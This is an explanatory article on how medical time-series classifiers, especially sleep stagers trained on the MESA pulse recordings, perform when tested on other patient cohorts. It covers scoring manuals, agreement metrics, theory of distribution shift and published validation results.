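# Cross-cohort generalisation of medical time-series classifiers

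## Patient cohorts, signals and scores

A medical time-series classifier is a program that assigns labels to recordings of the body over time, such as a heartbeat trace or a night of brain waves. Researchers build one from the recordings of a cohort, a group of patients whom one study or institution recruited and recorded. Cross-cohort generalisation is how well the classifier works on a different cohort, with other patients, equipment and staff, where it often performs worse.

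Kotzen, Charlton and colleagues (2022), in *SleepPPG-Net*, trained a neural network to recognise the stages of sleep from the pulse. The pulse recordings for training came from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a US study of older adults with a median age of 68, and none came from anyone under 54. The team then ran the network on recordings from the Cleveland Family Study (CFS), where the median age is 42 and a quarter of the patients are 21 or younger. Attia, Shani Hershkovich and colleagues (2024), in *SleepPPG-Net2*, worked with the same number of CFS recordings, 320, and found that 61 came from people under 18. MESA is the source cohort, which supplies the training data, and CFS is the target cohort. The two differ in case mix, the make-up of a cohort by age, sex, disease and severity.

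### What goes in and what comes out

The reference method for measuring sleep is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain, eye, muscle, heart and breathing signals. A technician gives each 30-second window, which sleep researchers call an epoch, one of several stages: wake, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of several depths of non-REM sleep. The technician decides mainly from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical signal.

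A classifier for wearable devices usually has no EEG. It uses the photoplethysmogram (PPG), the pulse signal from a light sensor at the finger or wrist, or the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. This can work because the brain systems that regulate sleep also regulate the autonomic nervous system, which affects heart rate and breathing. The link is indirect, and age, heart disease and drugs such as beta blockers also affect the pulse.

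In SleepPPG-Net, Kotzen and colleagues filter out most of the PPG signal above 8 Hz, resample it to about 34 values a second, clip extreme values and rescale the rest to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They pad or trim every night to ten hours, which gives 1,200 windows of 1,024 values each. For each window, the network outputs the probabilities of wake, light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep, and the most probable stage is the prediction. Resampling removes one difference between the cohorts, because the MESA recordings have 256 values a second and the CFS recordings 128. The network also receives demographic data about each patient, so case mix can affect the output directly as well as through the pulse.

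Classifiers for other medical signals work in much the same way, but their outputs cover different lengths of time. A rhythm classifier takes an ECG, often a ten-second strip, and returns one or more diagnoses for the whole strip, such as atrial fibrillation. A seizure detector takes many channels of EEG recorded over hours or days and returns the start and end times of seizures. A deterioration model for intensive care takes the patient's record, which combines vital signs measured at regular intervals with blood tests that staff order as needed. It returns a risk, such as the probability of sepsis within the next six hours, and updates it throughout the stay. The labels come from a cardiologist's reading for ECG, an expert's markings for EEG and, in intensive care, often a rule that researchers apply to the record itself.

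### Four sleep cohorts

Research on sleep staging from heart and pulse signals often uses four cohorts. MESA and the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS) grew out of research on cardiovascular disease. CFS began as a study of how sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, runs in families. The CAP Sleep Database comes from a sleep disorders centre in Parma, Italy, and is named after the cyclic alternating pattern, a periodic brain rhythm in non-REM sleep. Technicians scored the recordings using one of two manuals. Rechtschaffen and Kales (1968) edited the older one, *A Manual of Standardized Terminology, Techniques and Scoring System for Sleep Stages*, and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) published the newer one in 2007.

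| Cohort | Size | Age | Heart or pulse signal | Scoring manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS, visit 1 | 6,441 enrolled; 5,793 recordings shared | 40 and over, median 63 | ECG, no PPG | Rechtschaffen and Kales |
| MESA | 2,056 recordings shared; 2,054 usable for PPG work | 54 and over, mean 68 | PPG and ECG | AASM |
| CFS, visit 5 | 735 recordings shared; 320 in PPG studies, 259 of them from adults | median 42, including children | PPG and ECG | Rechtschaffen and Kales |
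| CAP | 108 recordings shared; 63 usable for PPG work | 18 and over among the 63 | PPG and ECG | Rechtschaffen and Kales |

Published papers disagree about several of these entries. The MESA Sleep Reading Center's *SRC Manual of Operations and Scoring Rules* (2014) prescribes the AASM rules of 2007, and the study's documentation guide, MESA (2014), lists the same criteria. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Validation of a Dual Cross-Attention Network for Automated Sleep Staging*, wrongly group MESA with CFS and CAP as cohorts that used the Rechtschaffen and Kales rules. The reading centre collected the MESA recordings between October 2010 and early 2013. Attia and colleagues name the right manual but date the recordings to 2000–2002, before the AASM rules existed.

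The scoring rules used for CFS are less certain. The National Sleep Research Resource, the US archive that distributes SHHS, MESA and CFS, says only that technicians used "current guidelines". Kotzen and colleagues and Attia and colleagues both name the Rechtschaffen and Kales rules. The dates support this, since the archive's records place the last CFS examination in February 2006, a year before the AASM manual. Li and colleagues describe their 320 CFS patients as adults, whereas Attia and colleagues had to remove 61 minors to reach an adult sample of 259.

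The reported number of participants in SHHS varies. The National Sleep Research Resource is not allowed to share data from participants in the Strong Heart Study, because of what it calls sovereignty issues, which leaves 5,804 of the 6,441 people. Kotzen and colleagues report 5,758 patients in their text and 5,767 in their table of databases. These differences are too small to matter, but CAP samples differ enough to affect comparisons. Attia and colleagues used 63 recordings after dropping 39 with missing channels and 6 with poor signal, while Li and colleagues used 24. Two scores on CAP may therefore come from quite different patients.

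None of the four cohorts is a random sample of potential sleep-tracker users. SHHS enrolled people aged 40 and over with no history of treatment for sleep apnoea, and several of its parent studies over-sampled snorers, according to the National Sleep Research Resource. CFS recruited families through members with a laboratory diagnosis of sleep apnoea. The recording setting also differed, as technicians recorded MESA participants at home but CFS participants in a laboratory.

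### Two manuals and four classes

Rechtschaffen and Kales divide the night into equal epochs, usually 30 seconds long, and give each epoch the stage that fills most of it. Apart from wake and REM sleep, they distinguish four stages. Stage 1 is the light sleep of the transition from waking. Stage 2 shows sleep spindles, which are bursts of 12 to 14 cycles per second, or K complexes, which are single large waves lasting over half a second. Stages 3 and 4 are defined by slow waves, which have a frequency of two cycles per second or less and measure more than 75 microvolts from peak to peak. These waves take up 20% to 50% of a Stage 3 epoch and more than 50% of a Stage 4 epoch. The AASM rules keep the 30-second epoch and name the stages W, N1, N2, N3 and R, with N3 combining Stages 3 and 4.

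To pool cohorts from both eras, researchers merge the labels into four classes: wake, REM sleep, light sleep (Stages 1 and 2, or N1 and N2) and deep sleep (Stages 3 and 4, or N3). Combining N1 and N2 also makes sense because they are hard to distinguish using the pulse signal.

The four-class scheme removes some differences between the manuals. The distinction between Stage 3 and Stage 4 no longer matters. Neither does the Rechtschaffen and Kales rule that keeps a spindle-free gap of under three minutes in Stage 2 and moves a longer one to Stage 1, since both stages count as light sleep. The boundary between light and deep sleep still depends on the height of the waves. Rechtschaffen and Kales warned that electrode resistance and placement change this height, and they required scorers to use one pair of positions, from the central scalp to the opposite ear. Their manual also has a category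 for epochs that body movement obscures, movement time, which has no equivalent in the four-class scheme.

Li and colleagues present one 45-minute stretch of sleep scored under both systems and conclude that the broad course of the night is much the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but five experts agreed on the AASM version and a single rater produced the other, so the scorers differ as well as the manual. The children in CFS raise a separate doubt, because Rechtschaffen and Kales described their system as "designed for adult humans".

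### Kappa and the limits of human scoring

Sleep researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between model and technician after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of epochs on which the model and the technician agree. C is the agreement expected by chance. For each stage, the share of epochs the model gave it is multiplied by the share the technician gave it, and C is the sum of these products. If both label 40% of epochs wake, 40% light sleep, 10% deep sleep and 10% REM sleep, and they agree on 80% of epochs, then C is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. A model that labelled every epoch light sleep would be right 40% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

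Kotzen and colleagues compute kappa for each patient and report the median, so half the patients score below the reported figure. Attia and colleagues report the median and also a kappa pooled over all epochs. The two measures can differ on the same predictions, so a comparison between papers has to use the same one.

The technician's scoring is an imperfect standard. Two experts who score the same night in five classes typically reach a kappa of about 0.76. In *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program*, more than 2,500 scorers staged the same 1,800 epochs and matched the majority's choice 82.6% of the time on average. Agreement was lower for N1 (63.0%) and N3 (67.4%). Merging N1 into light sleep hides the low agreement on N1, but the low agreement on N3 remains because N3 alone becomes the deep sleep class.

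According to the MESA documentation, three technicians scored the entire cohort, and in one reliability exercise all three scored the same nine nights. One scored an average of 5.2% of sleep as deep sleep, and another scored 11.6%. The first of these two scored 59% of the cohort and the second 21%. Kotzen and colleagues report that deep sleep made up a median of 5% of the whole recording in MESA and 12% in CFS. Age surely explains some of that gap, as deep sleep declines over adult life, but two technicians in one reading centre differed by a similar amount. Nine nights is a small sample, and a second exercise on 19 nights found close agreement, though only one of those two technicians took part. Scorers also flagged 548 of the 2,060 MESA nights because they found it hard to separate Stages 2 and 3.

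Each night in SHHS, MESA and CFS was scored by only one technician, so a model's kappa reflects both its own errors and that technician's habits. The human kappa of 0.76 is a rough guide to the best achievable score, not a strict ceiling. A model that always chose the majority's label would match the average scorer on 82.6% of epochs, probably more often than two individual scorers would match each other. A four-class model's kappa is also not directly comparable with 0.76. Merging N1 and N2 removes a common source of human disagreement, so two experts would probably agree more in four classes than in five, and the comparison favours the model. Recordings with several independent scorings allow a fairer comparison, and Alvarez-Estevez (2026) published 20 such nights in *PSG-IPA*.

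### Scores for events and risks

Kappa suits a task in which every epoch has a label. Seizures are rare, and a score per epoch says little about them. In a 24-hour recording with ten minutes of seizure, a detector that never fires is right 99.3% of the time. Researchers therefore count events. A detection that overlaps a marked seizure is a true positive, a seizure with no detection is a false negative, and a detection with no seizure is a false positive. The event-level F1 score combines them:

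F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If a detector finds eight of ten seizures and raises four false alarms, its F1 is 16 / 22, or 0.73. The result depends on the matching rule, for instance on how much a detection must overlap a seizure to count and whether two detections close together count as one.

The usual measure for risks and single diagnoses is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a model halved every risk it reported. A doctor who treats patients above a 20% risk, however, would then miss many of them.

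A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk go on to have it. A model can rank patients well in a new hospital and still be badly calibrated there, for example because the condition is half as common.

### Four tests and a reference

The same classifier can score very differently depending on who is in the test set. The easiest design tests on new patients from the source cohort. Kotzen and colleagues trained on 1,850 MESA patients and tested on 204 others, balancing the two groups by age, sex and severity of sleep apnoea. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training patients, but because the groups match, it cannot show how the model performs when the patients or equipment change. Some studies are less strict and put epochs from one person in both the training and test sets. *Advances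 in Sleep Stage Detection Using Wearable Physiological Signals* (2026), a review of 34 studies, reports that this inflates agreement.

An unadapted test, which some papers call zero-shot, runs the fixed model on a target cohort without training or tuning it on that cohort's patients. The MESA network's first run on CFS was an unadapted test. The score is what a clinic could expect if it installed the model unchanged.

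Transfer learning trains the model further on labelled recordings from the target cohort before the test. Kotzen and colleagues divided the 320 CFS patients into four groups of 80, trained the model further on three groups and tested it on the fourth, and rotated the groups until every patient had been tested once. The result applies to a clinic that can label a few hundred nights of its own. CFS patients belong to families, and Kotzen and colleagues describe a split by patient, so one relative can be in training while another is in the test.

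In a leave-one-cohort-out test, researchers train on all cohorts but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each cohort. Attia and colleagues did this for five cohorts, including CFS and CAP, but never held out MESA. The design gives several unadapted scores instead of one, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of target, though five cohorts are still a small sample of the world's clinics.

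Papers do not always say whether they tested a model on a new cohort without adapting it. Li and colleagues describe a validation on 9,738 people across nine datasets, but 7,344 of these people belong to the ECG datasets used to pretrain the model, that is, to obtain its starting weights. For the three PPG cohorts, they used cross-validation by patient, with training and test patients from the same cohort. These scores cannot replace a test on a new cohort without adaptation, however many people the validation includes.

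Even in a sound test without adaptation, a lower score on the target cohort may mean that the model transfers badly or that the target is harder, with sicker patients, noisier signals or less consistent labels. A target-trained reference helps to separate the two. Researchers train a model on some of the target cohort's patients and test it on others, which shows what score is attainable there. For example, if kappa were 0.75 on new source patients, 0.60 on the target without adaptation, and 0.66 for the reference, then 0.09 of the 0.15 fall would reflect a harder cohort and 0.06 a failure to transfer.

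The reference score depends on how much data the reference model was trained on. A model trained on part of CAP's 63 usable recordings will score lower than one trained on 1,850 patients of the same kind. The reference score is then too low, and the failure to transfer looks smaller than it is.

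## What theory predicts when the patients change

A target-trained reference shows how much of a fall in score comes from a harder cohort, but not what made the cohort harder. Statisticians have worked out which differences between cohorts change which scores, and which of those differences a researcher can correct for. They have mostly studied clinical prediction models in general, often logistic regressions that estimate a patient's risk from about ten variables, and seldom models that use pulse or heartbeat recordings. But the arithmetic holds for any classifier that outputs a label or a risk.

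### Three kinds of change

Let X stand for everything the classifier receives about a patient and Y for the correct label. The frequency of each combination of the two in a cohort, P(X, Y), factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the probability of a label for patients with a particular input. Each kind of change alters one factor and leaves the other unchanged.

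- **Case mix.** P(X) differs and P(Y | X) stays the same. The target cohort has more young patients, for instance, but a young patient with a certain pulse pattern is as likely to be in deep sleep there as in the source cohort.
- **Prevalence.** P(Y) differs and P(X | Y) stays the same. Deep sleep takes up more of the night, but it looks the same in the pulse.
- **Relation between signal and label.** The same input now goes with a different label, for a reason other than prevalence. A new sensor can cause this by distorting the pulse, and a new technician by drawing the line between light and deep sleep elsewhere. Treatment can do it too. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of an intensive care unit that intervenes early, so that fewer patients with the same vital signs deteriorate.

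Real cohorts usually differ in several of these ways at once. CFS differs from MESA in age, in the amount of deep sleep and probably in the scoring manual. Experiments that change one factor at a time can identify which difference reduces performance.

### What a researcher can correct without new labels

Reweighting works when only the case mix changes. Each source patient gets the weight P_target(X) / P_source(X), so patients of a type that is twice as common in the target count double, either in training or in estimating the expected score. This requires recordings from the target cohort but no labels. It fails when the source has no patients of a type found in the target. For example, reweighting MESA's older adults cannot make them represent the children and young adults in CFS.

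A pure change in prevalence needs only a correction to the predicted risks. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

If a condition affects 20% of the source cohort and 10% of the target, a predicted risk of 50% adjusts to 31%. The target prevalence can be estimated from unlabelled data. A classifier with sensitivity 0.90 (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity 0.90 (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) flags a share 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of patients when the prevalence is p. If it flags 18% of the new cohort, p is 10%, provided sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

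Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tried a correction of this kind on an ECG classifier. They ran EchoNext-Mini, a network trained at one New York hospital to detect structural heart disease and eleven component conditions, on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. The network's average predicted probability of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5.1% of patients had it. The overestimate was just as clear on the New York test set, so the move to Boston had not caused it. Otabor and colleagues adjusted the predictions using only the published prevalences in the training data, which brought the average for aortic stenosis within half a percentage point of the actual prevalence.

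The shift worked less well for some other conditions. For poor right ventricular function, the shifted predictions had 4% lower squared error than a constant guess at the local prevalence. Otabor and colleagues increased this improvement to 13.5% by refitting the scale with Boston labels. Neither method changes the order of patients much, so neither helps a classifier that ranks them badly.

A change in the relation between signal and label is the hard case. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* notes that correcting predictions is generally impossible without assumptions about what changed. If the change is known and technical, such as a different sampling rate, preprocessing can undo it. Otherwise someone has to label recordings from the target cohort.

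The number of labels needed depends on how much has changed. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,592 combinations of shift and sample size, each with a small target dataset and a related one. Adjusting only the model's intercept, which moves all risks up or down together, generally worked well but left the model poorly calibrated when the link between predictors and outcome had changed. Refitting the slope as well corrected this on average, but the results varied a lot from run to run. Weighting the related patients by their similarity to the target performed well under most kinds of shift, which is useful because researchers seldom know which kind is present.

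Labelling changes are easy to mistake for changes in the patients. If the technician scoring a new cohort had the habits of the MESA technician who scored twice as much deep sleep as a colleague, deep sleep would appear more prevalent, and a researcher might correct for it. The correction would improve agreement with the labels even though the patients had not changed.

Otabor and colleagues had a similar problem with the Boston records, where staff often left the grade for a condition blank. The study counted a blank as no disease, as the network's developers had. For aortic regurgitation, a leaking heart valve, the AUROC was 0.730 under this rule and 0.634 among patients with a recorded grade. Otabor and colleagues treat the two numbers as bounds.

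### Splitting a difference in score

Suppose both cohorts divide into the same groups, such as patients under 60 and patients over 60. For each group, let s be its share of the source cohort and t its share of the target cohort, and let a and b be the classifier's accuracy on it in the source and in the target. The overall accuracy is Σsa in the source and Σtb in the target, where Σ means a sum over groups. Adding and subtracting Σta splits the difference in two:

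Σtb − Σsa = Σ(t − s)a + Σt(b − a)

The composition part, Σ(t − s)a, is the change in accuracy we would see if only the mix of patients changed. The within-group part, Σt(b − a), is the change in accuracy on patients of the same kind.

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 for patients under 60 and 0.75 for patients over 60. In a source cohort with 20% of patients under 60, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.77. In a target cohort with 70% under 60, it would be 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.82. But if accuracy in the target is 0.05 lower in both groups, the overall accuracy there is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77, the same as in the source. The composition part of the change is +0.05 and the within-group part is −0.05, so a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the classifier had transferred with no loss of accuracy.

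Researchers can calculate the 0.82 before labelling any target recordings, because it depends only on source accuracies and target shares. It is a better reference point for the target score than 0.77.

One weakness of the split is that it depends on the order of the two steps. If accuracy falls by 0.10 among the under-60s and stays the same in the over-60s, the target accuracy is 0.75, a loss of 0.02. The formula above divides this into +0.05 for composition and −0.07 within groups. Weighting the within-group change by source shares, and the composition change by target accuracies, is equally valid and gives 0 for composition and −0.02 within groups. A paper that reports a split should state which version it used.

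The choice of groups also affects how the loss is divided. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term prediction error modifier for a patient characteristic associated with larger or smaller errors. If beta blockers make sleep harder to stage from the pulse, and more patients in the target take them, a split by age alone will put the resulting loss in the within-group part even though it comes from the mix of patients.

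Some groups also exist in only one cohort. MESA gives no source accuracy for people under 54, who make up more than half of CFS, so the formula can't be applied to them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing the relation between input and label only over the kinds of patient that both cohorts contain. Two further terms account for the change from the source mix of patients to this shared mix, and from the shared mix to the target mix.

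The within-group part can still reflect harder recordings as well as a failure to transfer. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates the two in simulations by using a predictor derived from the target distribution itself, the ideal version of a target-trained reference.

Accuracy splits in this way because it is an average over patients. The formula does not apply to kappa or AUROC, which are not such averages. Otabor and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 from 65 to 79 and 0.732 from 80 upwards, but 0.790 for all patients together. The overall figure is higher than that of any age band because it also depends on how patients in different bands are ranked against each other, and an 85-year-old with heart disease is easy to rank above a healthy 40-year-old.

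### Prevalence and the score of an unchanged classifier

Kappa changes with prevalence even if a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, applied to 1,000 epochs of which half are positive, is right 90% of the time and flags 500 epochs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

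If only 100 of the 1,000 epochs are positive, the detector finds 90 of them and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900, so it is still right 90% of the time. It now flags 18% of epochs, so chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or 0.59.

In the running example, deep sleep is more common in CFS (median 12%) than in MESA (median 5%). A deep-sleep detector with the same sensitivity and specificity in both cohorts would have a kappa of 0.43 at MESA's median and 0.63 at CFS's, so it would seem to improve greatly when moved from MESA to CFS.

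Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is even more sensitive to prevalence. For this detector it is 90 / 180 = 0.50 at 10% prevalence. At 1%, the detector finds 9 of the 10 true cases per 1,000 and raises 99 false alarms, so the value drops to 9 / 108, or 0.08. Prevalence in intensive care is near the low end of this range. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* puts the rate of deterioration in one cardiac unit at about 4.4% per five-minute window. At that rate, 29% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

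All these figures are calculated with fixed sensitivity and specificity, but in practice both often vary with prevalence. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A specialist clinic sees more cases of a disease than a general practice does, and its cases tend to be more advanced, which makes them easier to detect.

### Why AUROC depends on how varied the patients are

Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, but how much patients differ in risk does. In a cohort where half the patients have a 10% risk of an event and half have a 90% risk, a model that reports both risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.90. Of the patients who have the event, 90% come from the high-risk half, and of the patients without it, 90% come from the low-risk half. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the model ranks the pair correctly 81% of the time and ties them 18% of the time, and ties count half.

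In a second cohort, half the patients have a 40% risk and half a 60% risk. The model again predicts every patient's risk exactly, and half the patients again have the event. The AUROC is 0.60 because the patients' risks are too similar for anyone to rank them well from this information.

A fall in AUROC at a new hospital may therefore be weak evidence about the model. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, examined benchmark values as one way to judge such changes. A benchmark is the AUROC the model would reach on the new patients if its predicted risks were correct for them. The benchmark in the second cohort is 0.60, so an observed AUROC of 0.52 would be cause for concern, but 0.60 would not.

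Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that whether AUROC or calibration stays stable at a new clinic depends on the causal direction of the prediction. A diagnostic model infers a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from changes in the ECG. A new clinic then differs mostly in how common the disease is, which leaves AUROC stable but changes calibration. A prognostic model predicts a future effect from present causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new clinic then differs in its mix of causes, so calibration should stay stable while AUROC changes.

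Van Amsterdam checked the rule against a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models. The change in AUROC from the original study to later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the rule, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the registry had no figures for calibration. Sleep staging fits neither case cleanly, because the sleep stage alters the pulse, as in diagnosis, but age affects both the pulse and the amount of deep sleep. Van Amsterdam shows that neither guarantee applies when a third factor drives both input and label.

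If both AUROC and calibration stay the same at a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that its patients hardly differ from those at the original hospital. A change in only one of the two scores is better evidence that the model is robust.

### The case-mix framework

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed a procedure for this problem in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. They distinguish reproducibility (good performance on new patients of the same kind) from transportability (good performance on patients of a different kind). An outside hospital can test either, depending on its patients.

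Their procedure starts by measuring how different the two cohorts are, before anyone looks at the score. One method is to train a second model, the membership model, to tell from the predictors and the outcome which cohort a patient came from. Its AUROC is near 0.5 if the cohorts are alike and rises as they diverge. The other method compares the original model's predictions in the two cohorts. A wider spread of predictions in one cohort means that its patients are more varied and that the original model's expected AUROC is higher there. A difference in the average prediction means that one cohort's patients are at higher risk.

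The researcher next measures AUROC and calibration on the new cohort, as usual. Debray and colleagues describe calibration with two numbers. Calibration-in-the-large is 0 if the average predicted risk is correct and negative if it is too high. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. Finally, the researcher interprets these scores in light of the difference between the cohorts and decides how much of the model to refit.

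Debray and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. They developed the model on primary care patients and tested it on three other groups.

| Cohort | Patients | With thrombosis | Membership AUROC | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
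| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | −0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

The first validation cohort was almost indistinguishable from the development cohort, so it tested reproducibility. The model still overestimated risk there. Calibration-in-the-large was −0.52, meaning that a predicted risk of 22% corresponded to an actual risk of about 14%. Adjusting the intercept fixed this. The other two cohorts were clearly different from the development cohort, so they tested transportability. AUROC rose in both, as the wider spread of predictions had suggested it would. In secondary care it reached 0.85, but the model underestimated risk there and needed a new intercept and slope, so the higher AUROC does not prove that the model suits secondary care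 better.

By this standard, moving from MESA to CFS tests transportability. The age gap alone is large enough that every MESA patient is older than at least half of the CFS patients. Moving between two cohorts of older adults with similar equipment might test only reproducibility, even if the cohorts were on different continents.

To use the framework, a researcher needs patient-level data from the development cohort, or at least a published mean and spread of its predictions. The membership model can also detect differences only in the variables it receives, and Debray and colleagues suspect that predictors missing from their model explain the poor calibration in the third cohort. Raw pulse signals pose a different problem, since a membership model could separate two cohorts by some trivial feature of the sensor.

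### Why one or two outside cohorts are not enough

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* how a lucky choice of test cohort can mislead. They used patients from six academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict recurrence within five years, tested them at the others, and measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

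Among patients who had surgery alone at Johns Hopkins, 22% were alive without recurrence after five years. Models trained on these patients had an average gap below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the figures were 25% and 24%. In Graz, where the figure was 62%, the gap was nearly 0.35. Testing only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have missed this failure, even though the two cities are on different continents.

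Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration worsened as the cohorts became less alike, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. I would not rely on the exact values.

The 20 pairs in each analysis come from only five hospitals, so they are not independent. The similarity measure also includes the outcome, and a model that has learned a high recurrence rate is bound to overestimate risk where recurrence is rare, as the example of Graz shows.

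Bertsimas and colleagues also tried a simple rule for choosing a hospital's model, which was to take the one from the cohort with the closest average outcome. For surgery alone, this rule picked the best or second-best calibrated model at every hospital. But good calibration did not always make a model useful. The Graz models were well calibrated for Cleveland, another low-risk cohort, but gave nearly everyone there a risk between 20% and 45%, which gives a surgeon little help in deciding whom to treat further.

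### Validation for an intended population

The right test cohort depends on where the model will be used. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) ask researchers to specify three things that can differ between development and use: the patients, the clinical context and the technical requirements. The validation gap is the distance between the validation study and the intended use. For a sleep tracker meant for adults at home, a test on CFS has a wide gap because CFS differs in both its patients and its laboratory setting.

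Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation. About 56% described its goal or the type of transfer specifically, 26% described them vaguely, and 19% only discussed external validation as future work.

Once the intended population is clear, a researcher can weight the validation patients to match it. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, proposed this as a way to separate the effect of case mix on AUROC from a failure of the model. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, extended the idea with data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days of a catheter-based heart valve replacement,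 tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital as the test site in turn.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues scored the model with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. In four of the five rotations, the model did worse at the outside hospital than on new patients from the training hospitals. The researchers then weighted the outside patients to resemble the training patients. This shrank or removed the gap at three of the four hospitals, so the gap there was mostly due to differences between the patients. The gap remained at the fourth hospital, which suggests a problem with the model or a change in the relation between predictors and death.

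That result is the relevant one if the model will stay at the training hospitals. If the outside hospital wants to use the model, that hospital's unusual patients count too, and giving them little weight would hide poor performance on them. To study this case, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and reconstructs it, on the training hospitals only. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients badly, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. In all five rotations, the prediction model had a clearly worse Brier score on unusual patients than on familiar ones.

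Part of that difference may come from a higher death rate rather than from transfer. Even a perfectly calibrated model's Brier score rises with the death rate when deaths are rare. A model that gives every patient the group's average risk scores 0.03 in a group where 3% die and 0.09 in a group where 10% die. Unusual patients may well be sicker, in which case even a model trained on them would score worse on them than on the rest.

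## Testing a fixed model on an unseen cohort

Several teams have trained sleep stagers on MESA and tested them on CFS without adaptation. All found that kappa fell, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to nearly 0.2. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, and some from differences in which patients each team counted as CFS.

### SleepPPG-Net on CFS

Kotzen and colleagues designed SleepPPG-Net to work directly on the pulse wave, without first measuring the heart rate. The network takes in the whole night as one series of 1,228,800 values and passes it through eight blocks of convolutions, which slide short filters along the series. Each block halves the length of the series and extracts more complex shapes than the block before. The network then regroups the result into the night's 1,200 windows of 30 seconds and compresses each window to 128 numbers. Two further sets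 of filters combine information across windows. The spacing between the windows that a filter combines doubles from layer to layer, so the prediction for one window can draw on more than three hours of the surrounding night. That context is useful because sleep stages recur in cycles.

The team started from weights learned from SHHS ECG recordings, then trained the model for five epochs on the 1,850 MESA patients.

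The paper also includes two comparison models based on earlier published designs. The feature model takes hand-designed measurements of each window, 21 describing the variation between heartbeats and 41 describing the shape of the pulse. The pulse-rate model takes only the pulse rate over time, as 64 values per window. Both depend on software that finds the peak of every pulse. All three models had the same ECG pretraining and the same MESA training patients. The table gives the median per-patient kappa, with median accuracy in brackets.

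| Model | 204 held-out MESA patients | 320 CFS patients, unadapted | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature model | 0.66 (78%) | 0.47 (63%) | −0.19 |
| Pulse-rate model | 0.69 (80%) | 0.53 (69%) | −0.16 |
| SleepPPG-Net | 0.75 (84%) | 0.67 (76%) | −0.08 |

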